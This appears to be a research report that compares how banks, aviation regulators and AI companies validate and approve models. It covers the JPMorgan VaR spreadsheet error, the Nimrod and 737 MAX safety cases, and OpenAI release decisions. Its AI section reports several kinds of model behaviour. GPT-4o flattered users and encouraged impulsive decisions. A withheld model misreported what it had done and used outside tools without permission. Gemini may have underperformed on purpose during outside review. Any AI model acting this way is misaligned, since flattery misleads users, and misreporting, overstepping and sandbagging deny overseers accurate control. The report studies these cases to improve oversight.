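The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, had to approve the model. Staff in the office pressed the group to hurry. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up, and thought this may have made them more willing to overlook practical flaws. The reviewers accepted limited back-testing because the office didn't have enough old records of its positions to do more.

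The reviewers did notice the most important weakness. They found that the office calculated VaR on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to the finance magazine CFO. They approved the model on 30 January with a plan for the office to automate the calculation at the same time, but the office went on using the spreadsheets. The task force found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking the plan was possible, and that nobody checked whether the office had carried it out.

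The office's reported VaR immediately fell by about half, which ended the breach. JPMorgan initially reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office for the first quarter of 2012. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. During that quarter, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

Part of the fall in reported risk came from a formula error that lowered the VaR (Treasury & Risk, *Spreadsheet Snags*, 2013). The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. This made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The bank found the mistake only after deciding to stop using the model.

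The bank had received a warning in April, when another spreadsheet error left a day's loss of $400 million out of the VaR. PFI's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* also mentions that someone elsewhere in the bank spotted it. The office corrected the figure but treated the error as a one-off and did not investigate further. By the end of 2012 the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

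A reviewer who reran the spreadsheet would have got the same wrong answer, but one who wrote her own version from the description would probably have got volatility figures twice as high. Repeating an AI evaluation differs from designing a new one in the same way. Writing the independent version would have cost little compared with the loss.

The reviewers seem to have been competent enough to see the danger, and they worked outside the office that wanted the model. But they lacked the authority to enforce their condition, or perhaps the will to use it. The office's own risk staff didn't make up for this. CFO reports that some of them didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job. Nobody seems to have been personally answerable for checking that the automation took place, which is the kind of gap Britain's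 later Senior Managers Regime was meant to close.

It is harder to say how much of the loss better validation would have prevented. The traders' bets lost the money, and the model only made them look safer. The Senate investigators thought the lower VaR had allowed the office to take on more risk. They also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's five main risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers usually responded by raising the limit or ignoring the breach. The managers might have done the same with an accurate VaR.

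The JPMorgan case happened less than ten months after SR 11-7 came out, so the bank may not have fully adapted to it. Under the 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, the VaR model would still count as a model, but simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets is excluded. A bank that read this exclusion too broadly might not check the kind of formulas that went wrong at JPMorgan.

### Risk estimates and real defaults

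Evidence covering many banks comes mostly from the models they use to calculate their capital requirements. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, or capital, which absorbs losses. The amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. If a €100 loan has a risk weight of 50%, it adds €50 to the total, and under a basic requirement of 8% the bank needs €4 of capital for it. Since 2007, large European banks have been able to set these weights with their own models, with a supervisor's permission, so a bank saves money if its model underestimates risk.

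The European Central Bank (ECB) checked many of these models in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, which ran from 2016 to 2021. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. European law had already required the banks to validate the models, and supervisors had approved them. The corrections and limits that followed added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of about 12% for the models under review. At a capital ratio of 8%, that increase requires €22 billion of additional capital.

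These figures show that a second, better-resourced check found many problems that earlier checks had missed or tolerated. The original estimates were not necessarily 12% too low, because the ECB also wanted banks in different countries to apply the rules in the same way, and some of the increase came from stricter or more uniform interpretation. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their own models once they had fixed the problems.

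Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared such estimates with what happened to the loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks had moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for a while a bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own model and others still under the older, simpler rules. The researchers could compare the two groups at the same banks in the same economic conditions.

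A 2016 version of the study reported that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would mean 50 to 100 more defaults than the bank had told its supervisor to expect. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights but higher default, loss and interest rates.

The higher interest rates suggest that somebody in the bank knew these loans were risky, while the supervisor received a lower risk estimate from the model. If the modellers had simply failed to foresee the financial crisis, the banks would have had no reason to charge these borrowers more. But banks might charge more for other reasons, such as facing less competition for those customers, so the rates don't prove that anyone misled the supervisor on purpose.

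American evidence points in a similar direction. Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk, using large loans that several banks had made together. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017) similarly found that after a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk (VaR) more often in the next quarter.

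### What the failures can show

Many of the models in these studies had passed a check by people who didn't build them. Validation evidently didn't remove the bias, perhaps because validators work for the same bank as the modellers, and the bank gains if the model shows less risk. Separating the two groups addresses the modellers' attachment to their own work but does little about the interest both groups share with their employer. An internal reviewer at an AI company is in much the same position.

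Even so, the banks' estimates might have been much worse without independent validation. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing similar banks with and without it. Failures also attract more attention than successes. The Senate held hearings on a model that JPMorgan's reviewers let through, but a bank has no reason to announce that a validator sent back a faulty model.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve adopted SR 11-7 in 2011, while the FDIC, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it only in 2017. Researchers might be able to make a rough comparison by checking whether forecasts improved first at the banks that came under it earlier. The $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 might allow another comparison in a few years, if banks just below it cut back on validation and those just above it don't. Both comparisons would be imperfect, because banks on both sides could choose to validate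 anyway, and the agencies enforce the new guidance so lightly that the threshold may make little difference.

Banks could learn more from records they already keep. SR 26-2 describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice, and validators write down what they find. A bank could use these records to work out how often validators demanded changes, and whether the models they objected to later made larger errors than the ones they passed. Supervisors could collect the same figures from many banks without naming them. AI companies are just starting to build such records and could agree to compile these figures from the beginning.

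### From loan models to frontier models

Banks, like AI reviewers, have to check models they can't fully inspect. They buy many models from vendors, who may keep the code, data and method secret. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators still expect a bank to understand how such a model is designed and to compare its results with what happens afterwards. The comparison is often easier, because the bank has its own customers' records and doesn't need the vendor's permission to study them.

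Validation gets harder when the vendor's product is a large language model. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* gives the example of a bank that uses a vendor's assistant to sort credit applications. American law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision, however complex the model is. If only the vendor could explain the assistant's output, and the contract doesn't require it to, the bank may be unable to tell whether the reasons it gives applicants are true. The vendor may also update the model after the bank has validated it, so that the validation covers a version the bank no longer uses.

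According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks for models that come from third parties or change continuously. It isn't clear from this whether such models should get more independent checks or fewer. There is a case for more, since the bank has less information of its own, but in practice it is tempting to rely on the vendor's tests.

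Banks also commonly struggle to find qualified validators. A good validator has to be able to do much of what the modellers do, and those skills usually pay at least as well on the building side. Banks deal with this partly by ranking their models. Under SR 26-2, a model that affects a large portfolio gets a rigorous review, but the bank may do little more than list a minor model and watch for changes. An AI company could likewise concentrate its best reviewers on its most capable models and on the few claims that would change a release decision. The ranking would need an independent check, because a builder who wants a quick launch has a reason to call a model a minor update.

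A bank's validator can count the loans that default each year, but AI companies have no comparable feedback on catastrophic risk. Suppose an AI company estimates that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, when the true figure is 1%. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 90% of the time, compared with 99% if the estimate were right. A validator would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a catastrophe about which figure was correct, and no company keeps a model in service for that long.

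AI companies can count smaller failures, such as successful attacks on a model's safeguards or agents that get into systems they weren't supposed to reach. Banks similarly treat days when losses exceed VaR as frequent, affordable warnings about rarer disasters. But a loss slightly above VaR is the same kind of event as a ruinous one, while nobody knows how well the number of minor AI incidents predicts a catastrophe. A loan model also can't behave differently because a validator is watching, whereas the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't rule out that Gemini had underperformed on purpose.

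Banks can also hold more capital when they don't fully trust a model, so that if the model is wrong, the owners lose money before depositors do. An AI company can reduce the chance of harm by restricting who uses a model or what it can do, but no reserve of money would compensate for a large loss of life among people who never used the model.

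## What safety cases and delegated certification did in aviation

When a bank approves a faulty model, the details usually stay inside the bank, but investigators of an aircraft crash can often get the drafts, emails and minutes and work out what people knew when they signed. Two such investigations are particularly useful because the approvals worked in nearly opposite ways. In Britain, separate organisations wrote, checked and accepted the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX airliner.

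### Three organisations and one safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, added to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

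The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss for the defence secretary. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), put much of the blame on the aircraft's safety case, which was meant to find such dangers. According to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

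BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, carried out the first two of the safety case's three phases. Its engineers had to identify the hazards that could destroy a Nimrod and assess how well existing precautions controlled them. They left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

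The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, so it should have noticed the gaps. It sent someone poorly briefed to the most important meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The approver was the Ministry of Defence project team that looked after the Nimrod fleet. The team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, and it accepted BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

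The project team and QinetiQ could probably have found the problem without better access, by reading the reports they had. Each may have relied on the other to do so, which would be the kind of shirking Scott Sagan warned about. Haddon-Cave gives a simpler explanation, that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

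A long record without accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test results, the true rate could still be as high as one fire in 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would lose an aircraft about once a decade. The Nimrod's record was also a poor guide to its future, because the aircraft were ageing and the air force had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

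The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, might have questioned the assumption, but they had no part in the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that very few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described a wider pattern in which power over decisions and budgets had moved away from the people with the most direct working knowledge. At the time, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

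### Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind people that they exist to manage risk and that nobody should assume the aircraft is safe. He said each one should be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the danger and based on a single register of risks. He also wanted the ministry to stop outsourcing them and to give the people who fly and maintain an aircraft a major role in writing its Risk Case.

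A shorter safety case would probably have helped with the Nimrod, because an open fire hazard is hard to overlook on a list of ten. Haddon-Cave thought contractors often wrote long documents to justify their invoices. The disadvantage of a short document is that the approver depends heavily on the author's choice of what to include. She needs access to the full hazard register and enough knowledge to choose which entries to check.

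His advice on ownership is harder to apply. He wanted the regulator to own each aircraft's Risk Case and to write it with the armed services. This would have kept the knowledge inside the armed forces, but a regulator may find it difficult to criticise a document it owns. He also wanted regulation to be thoroughly independent, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator owning the Risk Case.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority, which he particularly welcomed in a December 2009 statement (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009). But the government told Parliament that the authority would provide assurance, while the heads of the armed services would still decide whether an aircraft was safe to enter service (Blackburn, *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*). The authority is therefore mainly a reviewer,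 and the approver is a senior officer whose own crews will fly in the aircraft.

Many of Haddon-Cave's criticisms were not new. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that safety cases written by outside consultants didn't work, and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the railway. The inquiry began publishing its findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. This may help, but the Nimrod's history suggests that organisations can repeat mistakes even after someone has clearly described them.

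### How Boeing's employees came to act for the regulator

Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work to manufacturers, which have more experts. In the United States, the FAA authorises a unit inside Boeing to examine parts of a design and decide whether they comply with the rules. Members of the unit act for the FAA but remain Boeing employees. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, and the office that makes them also has to oversee Boeing's unit.

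Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a modified version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the rule for changed products, Boeing had to show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affected, complied with the regulations, but nobody had to reassess the rest of the aircraft. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous model and sat in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, when it could tilt the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it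 tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS could do this repeatedly, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, bad readings from a sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

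People inside Boeing had seen parts of the danger years earlier. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2013 meeting about how to present MCAS. Boeing planned to describe it as part of an existing function to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing wasn't required to tell the FAA about this test, and did not. In 2016 an employee acting for the FAA asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. The employee didn't pass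 these concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that certification documents did not consistently reflect the changes to MCAS as it grew from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. The review team, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found the information so scattered that it was difficult to assess the whole function. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual too, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training didn't fully know what it did. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who evaluated training. A jury acquitted one of them the following year.

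The FAA failed to share some information internally. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency's flight test staff knew about the change that let MCAS operate at low speeds, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for training did not. At Boeing, according to the House committee, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

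### What investigators made of the FAA's expertise

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. Too few FAA specialists may have worked on the MAX because of staff shortages, and some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The team also reported signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. It did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stays closely involved. It recommended a review of whether the FAA had enough experienced engineers, and thought Boeing's delegates should be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

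The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was more critical of delegation, which it thought created inherent conflicts of interest. It also found several cases in which FAA specialists had judged a Boeing aircraft design potentially unsafe or in breach of the rules, but their managers overruled them at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% didn't believe it would deal with safety concerns.

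Neither investigation was ideal for determining whether delegation itself is dangerous. The FAA set up the technical review and chose its scope, while one party's staff wrote the committee's report. The safety record before the MAX partly supports the technical review's view. Only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years, even though delegation was routine. But better pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record, so it can't show whether less delegation would have made aircraft even safer.

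### The 2020 reform and Boeing's position in 2026

In response, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who will act on its behalf, and supervisors face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. The FAA also can't delegate certain decisions about critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules address many of the failures with MCAS, but they still let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA.

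An expert panel set up under the Act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that the company had reorganised its unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to punish employees for decisions made on the FAA's behalf. Managers still had some opportunities, particularly when setting pay and choosing whom to lay off.

In 2019 the FAA withdrew Boeing's right to certify each finished MAX as safe to fly. From late September 2025 it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's delegates taking alternate weeks. Boeing kept its wider authorisation, which covers design work, throughout this period. The FAA renewed that authorisation for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees were still acting for the regulator in 2026.

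### Which view of sign-off the crashes support

| | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the evidence | BAE Systems | Boeing |
| Who approved it | A separate team at the Ministry of Defence | The FAA, and Boeing employees acting for it |
| Who could have exposed the danger | Anyone who read BAE's reports carefully, and perhaps the crews | Some of Boeing's engineers and test pilots |
| Why the approver missed it | It didn't read the reports properly and assumed the aircraft was safe | It had too few experts involved, and Boeing didn't tell it important facts |

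The Nimrod example shows that a separate approver gives little protection if nobody there studies the evidence. The project team and QinetiQ were both separate from BAE, and neither stopped the safety case. The example doesn't support leaving approval with the builder either, because BAE had hidden how much work it had left undone. It does support a narrower form of the Robens committee's principle, since the crews who would fly in the aircraft knew it well and had good reason to want it safe.

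The MAX is stronger evidence against leaving approval with people who know the system. Boeing's delegates knew the design well enough to raise the right questions, but they worked for a company that was competing with Airbus and wanted to avoid extra pilot training. People argue for independent approval because of incentives like these. However, the FAA was independent and had the legal power to refuse approval. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it kept formal authority over MCAS while Boeing had real authority.

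The third view, that independent approvers need technical knowledge of their own, fits both accidents best. Having to explain the Nimrod's main fire hazards without notes would have forced a knowledgeable engineer at the ministry to read the reports. An FAA engineer who heard directly from Boeing's delegates might have asked why MCAS relied on one sensor. But access and technical staff aren't enough if people don't use them, as happened with the Nimrod, or if managers overrule their specialists, as happened at the FAA.

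The third view could become too easy to defend. If it requires approvers to have competence, access, diligence and the power to refuse, then in almost any failure they will turn out to have lacked at least one. To test the view fairly, researchers would also need to study approvals that went well and check whether those approvers had all four.

### Do safety cases work?

The Nimrod investigation raised doubts about safety cases generally, because BAE and the project team had followed an established method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the best-known critic of that method. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they would do better to start by asking how it could cause an accident. Haddon-Cave similarly described many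 military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept in *Safety Cases* that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of a project. They also admit that the evidence for safety cases is poor. This admission carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, which helped develop the method.

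One way to reduce the bias is to change the claim. Haddon-Cave agreed with two other York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that people writing a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is necessary. Another way is to have someone else attack the argument, as outside reviewers did with their counter-cases to Google DeepMind's safety case. Kelly warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody skilled enough to challenge it. Neither remedy would have helped the Nimrod much unless someone had read the result.

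Defenders of safety cases also cite Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. He was well placed to judge, but his conclusion mainly shows that someone should have investigated the hot pipe properly. A good hazard analysis might have led to the same repair without anyone writing a structured argument.

Habli and colleagues found almost no research that tests whether safety cases are worth their cost. The main review of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on interviews with practitioners and on published work with very little systematic evidence. People who have spent years writing safety cases may sincerely overrate them. Controlled studies are rare, partly because a company would have to pay for safety work on the same system twice and partly because few safety cases are public.

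A safety case that finds some hazards could still be a poor choice if spending the same money another way would find more. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed rules that tell engineers what to build and test. The results may vary by industry. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and concluded that hospitals might benefit more from using safety cases to set out their risks than from using them to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe.

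An AI company could run a small version of the missing experiment with planted faults, like the test for shirking among approvers. Some reviewers would get the evidence as a safety case, and others would get it as a list of hazards. This would test whether the format makes reviewers more or less critical, which is central to Leveson's argument, but it wouldn't show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

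### What AI companies could copy

Many of the roles and records in these accidents have rough counterparts at AI companies.

| Aviation | AI companies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Company staff who apply its safety policy | They don't act for a regulator |
| An independent adviser such as QinetiQ | An outside reviewer such as METR | The company usually decides what the reviewer can see |
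| Crews and maintenance engineers | Staff who watch for misuse and failures in released models | The model they know best is usually an older one |
| A register of hazards | A list of defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine part of the safety case if true | Nobody has decades of accident reports to start from |
| Records of design changes | Saved snapshots of the model and training records | Further training can change many abilities at once |

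Boeing made MCAS more powerful without properly redoing the safety analysis, and an AI company can create a similar gap by training a model further after the main tests. Anthropic left such a gap when it ran biology tests on an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos 5. An approver could ask for a list of every change since each important test, and for a named person to explain why the result still applies.

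The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that the rule for changed products worked well for separate changes but didn't deal adequately with their combined effects. Similarly, an AI company that compares each new model only with the one before it could miss a gradual increase in risk, even if every comparison is accurate.

AI companies could also be more precise about what a signature means. British defence procedures distinguish three kinds. A signer can agree that a safety report fairly describes the situation as far as they know, endorse it as consistent with policy and good practice, or authorise it, which also means accepting responsibility. An executive who can't judge the biology tests might still be able to authorise a release honestly, as long as someone who can judge them has also signed.

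Aviation's use of failure rates is much harder to copy. Under American and European rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimate this partly from how often individual components fail, and AI companies don't have comparable figures for the parts of a model. Even in aviation the calculation can go wrong, as it did when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS.

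They also have no equivalent of the aviation standards that set how much checking software needs for a given level of danger. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence directly, using part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. With only 95% confidence in each, and independent doubts, her overall confidence would be about 70%. With 50 components, she would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

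A safety case with several separate arguments for the same conclusion could be stronger than one with a single argument, because one argument might fail without undermining the others. But few people could honestly claim 99.9% confidence in a judgement about what an unfamiliar model will do.

Aircraft designs also change more slowly than AI models. Boeing and the FAA had almost five years to certify the MAX, a version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. More time would probably help AI reviewers, though the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and missed the main danger. An aircraft also can't carry paying passengers before certification, whereas an AI company can use a new model internally long before its public release. Stix and colleagues propose that companies prepare a system card before internal use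 and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect many of the executives who make the decisions to have limited technical knowledge, and recommend presenting confidence to them visually where possible. Haddon-Cave had seen safety arguments drawn as charts several yards long, and warned that complicated diagrams can make people overconfident. Since 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were still open, a chart for executives should probably be simple enough to show which hazards are open.

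## Release decisions at AI companies in which testers and deciders disagreed

Nobody seems to have investigated an AI company's release decision as thoroughly as Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod. The few disagreements that outsiders know about came to light through a company's own post-mortem, complaints by former directors, and press reports. Four of the best-documented cases involve OpenAI, though not all of them clearly involve a disagreement between the people who knew the model and the people who approved it. An approver may never hear a warning, may hear it and overrule it, or may follow a rule under which that kind of warning doesn't count.

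### What OpenAI's board knew before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him stepped down.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave some of the board's reasons in a podcast interview the following May. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked.

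The journalist Keach Hagey gives two examples in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new products before release. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The directors learned of this when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting where nobody had brought it up.

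Microsoft first denied a former OpenAI researcher's account of the India test, but acknowledged in 2024 that its search engine had used an early version of GPT-4 in small trials before the safety board reviewed it. This acknowledgment doesn't establish what Altman knew or told the directors.

Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner's account and the firm's conclusion do not necessarily conflict, because a director can lose trust in what she hears about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

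Some of the directors' evidence was second-hand. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal after compiling a long memo about Altman's conduct. He testified in 2025 that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

If Hagey's account is right, the directors lacked information that would have been easy to give them. They could find out whether the safety board had approved a feature without understanding GPT-4, and Toner did so by asking for the record. If the safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they wouldn't have had to rely on the chief executive's version, whether any errors in it were deliberate or not.

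### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the company decided to release the update.

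OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which made the model more likely to write answers that users rate highly. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Boeing's regulators had similar difficulty with the combined effects of separate changes to the 737 MAX.

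Before launch, OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests of deception and of hallucination (making things up) mainly tracked progress.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
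- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that the company could compare their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

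OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed its standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't put their concern into numbers. But Boisjoly knew which part worried him and why, while the testers had noticed something without identifying it. When the decision-makers overruled their warning, nobody could have told them precisely what was wrong.

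A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. Suppose flattery raises the share of ordinary conversations that get a thumbs-up by one percentage point, but in one conversation in 1,000 it encourages someone in a crisis to do something dangerous. For every 1,000 conversations, the company gains about ten thumbs-ups and loses at most one, so the average rating improves. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

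The testers' unease might have deserved more weight than the users' approval. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. If users like sycophantic updates as much as sound ones, their approval doesn't lower that figure. A real approver would need a record of how often testers' past impressions were right, which the post-mortem doesn't mention.

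OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. The company committed to acting on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", correcting its earlier rule of favouring what it could measure.

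OpenAI didn't say in its post-mortem who would weigh the testers' impressions in future, or what testers could do if managers ignored them. It wrote only that "we" launched the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers took part in the decision or whether the person who made it had spoken to them. Nearly everything known about the disagreement comes from OpenAI, although users could see the sycophancy for themselves.

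### The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, concerns that researchers raised about a model's behaviour during internal testing did stop a launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with a task without asking permission, at times using outside tools even if this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help.

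In early 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. By September 2026 it had a "blocking alignment evaluation process", as OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes it, before staff could use such models internally. This fits the promise the company made after the GPT-4o update, but more recent events may have mattered more. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, the policy that covers severe risks, and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

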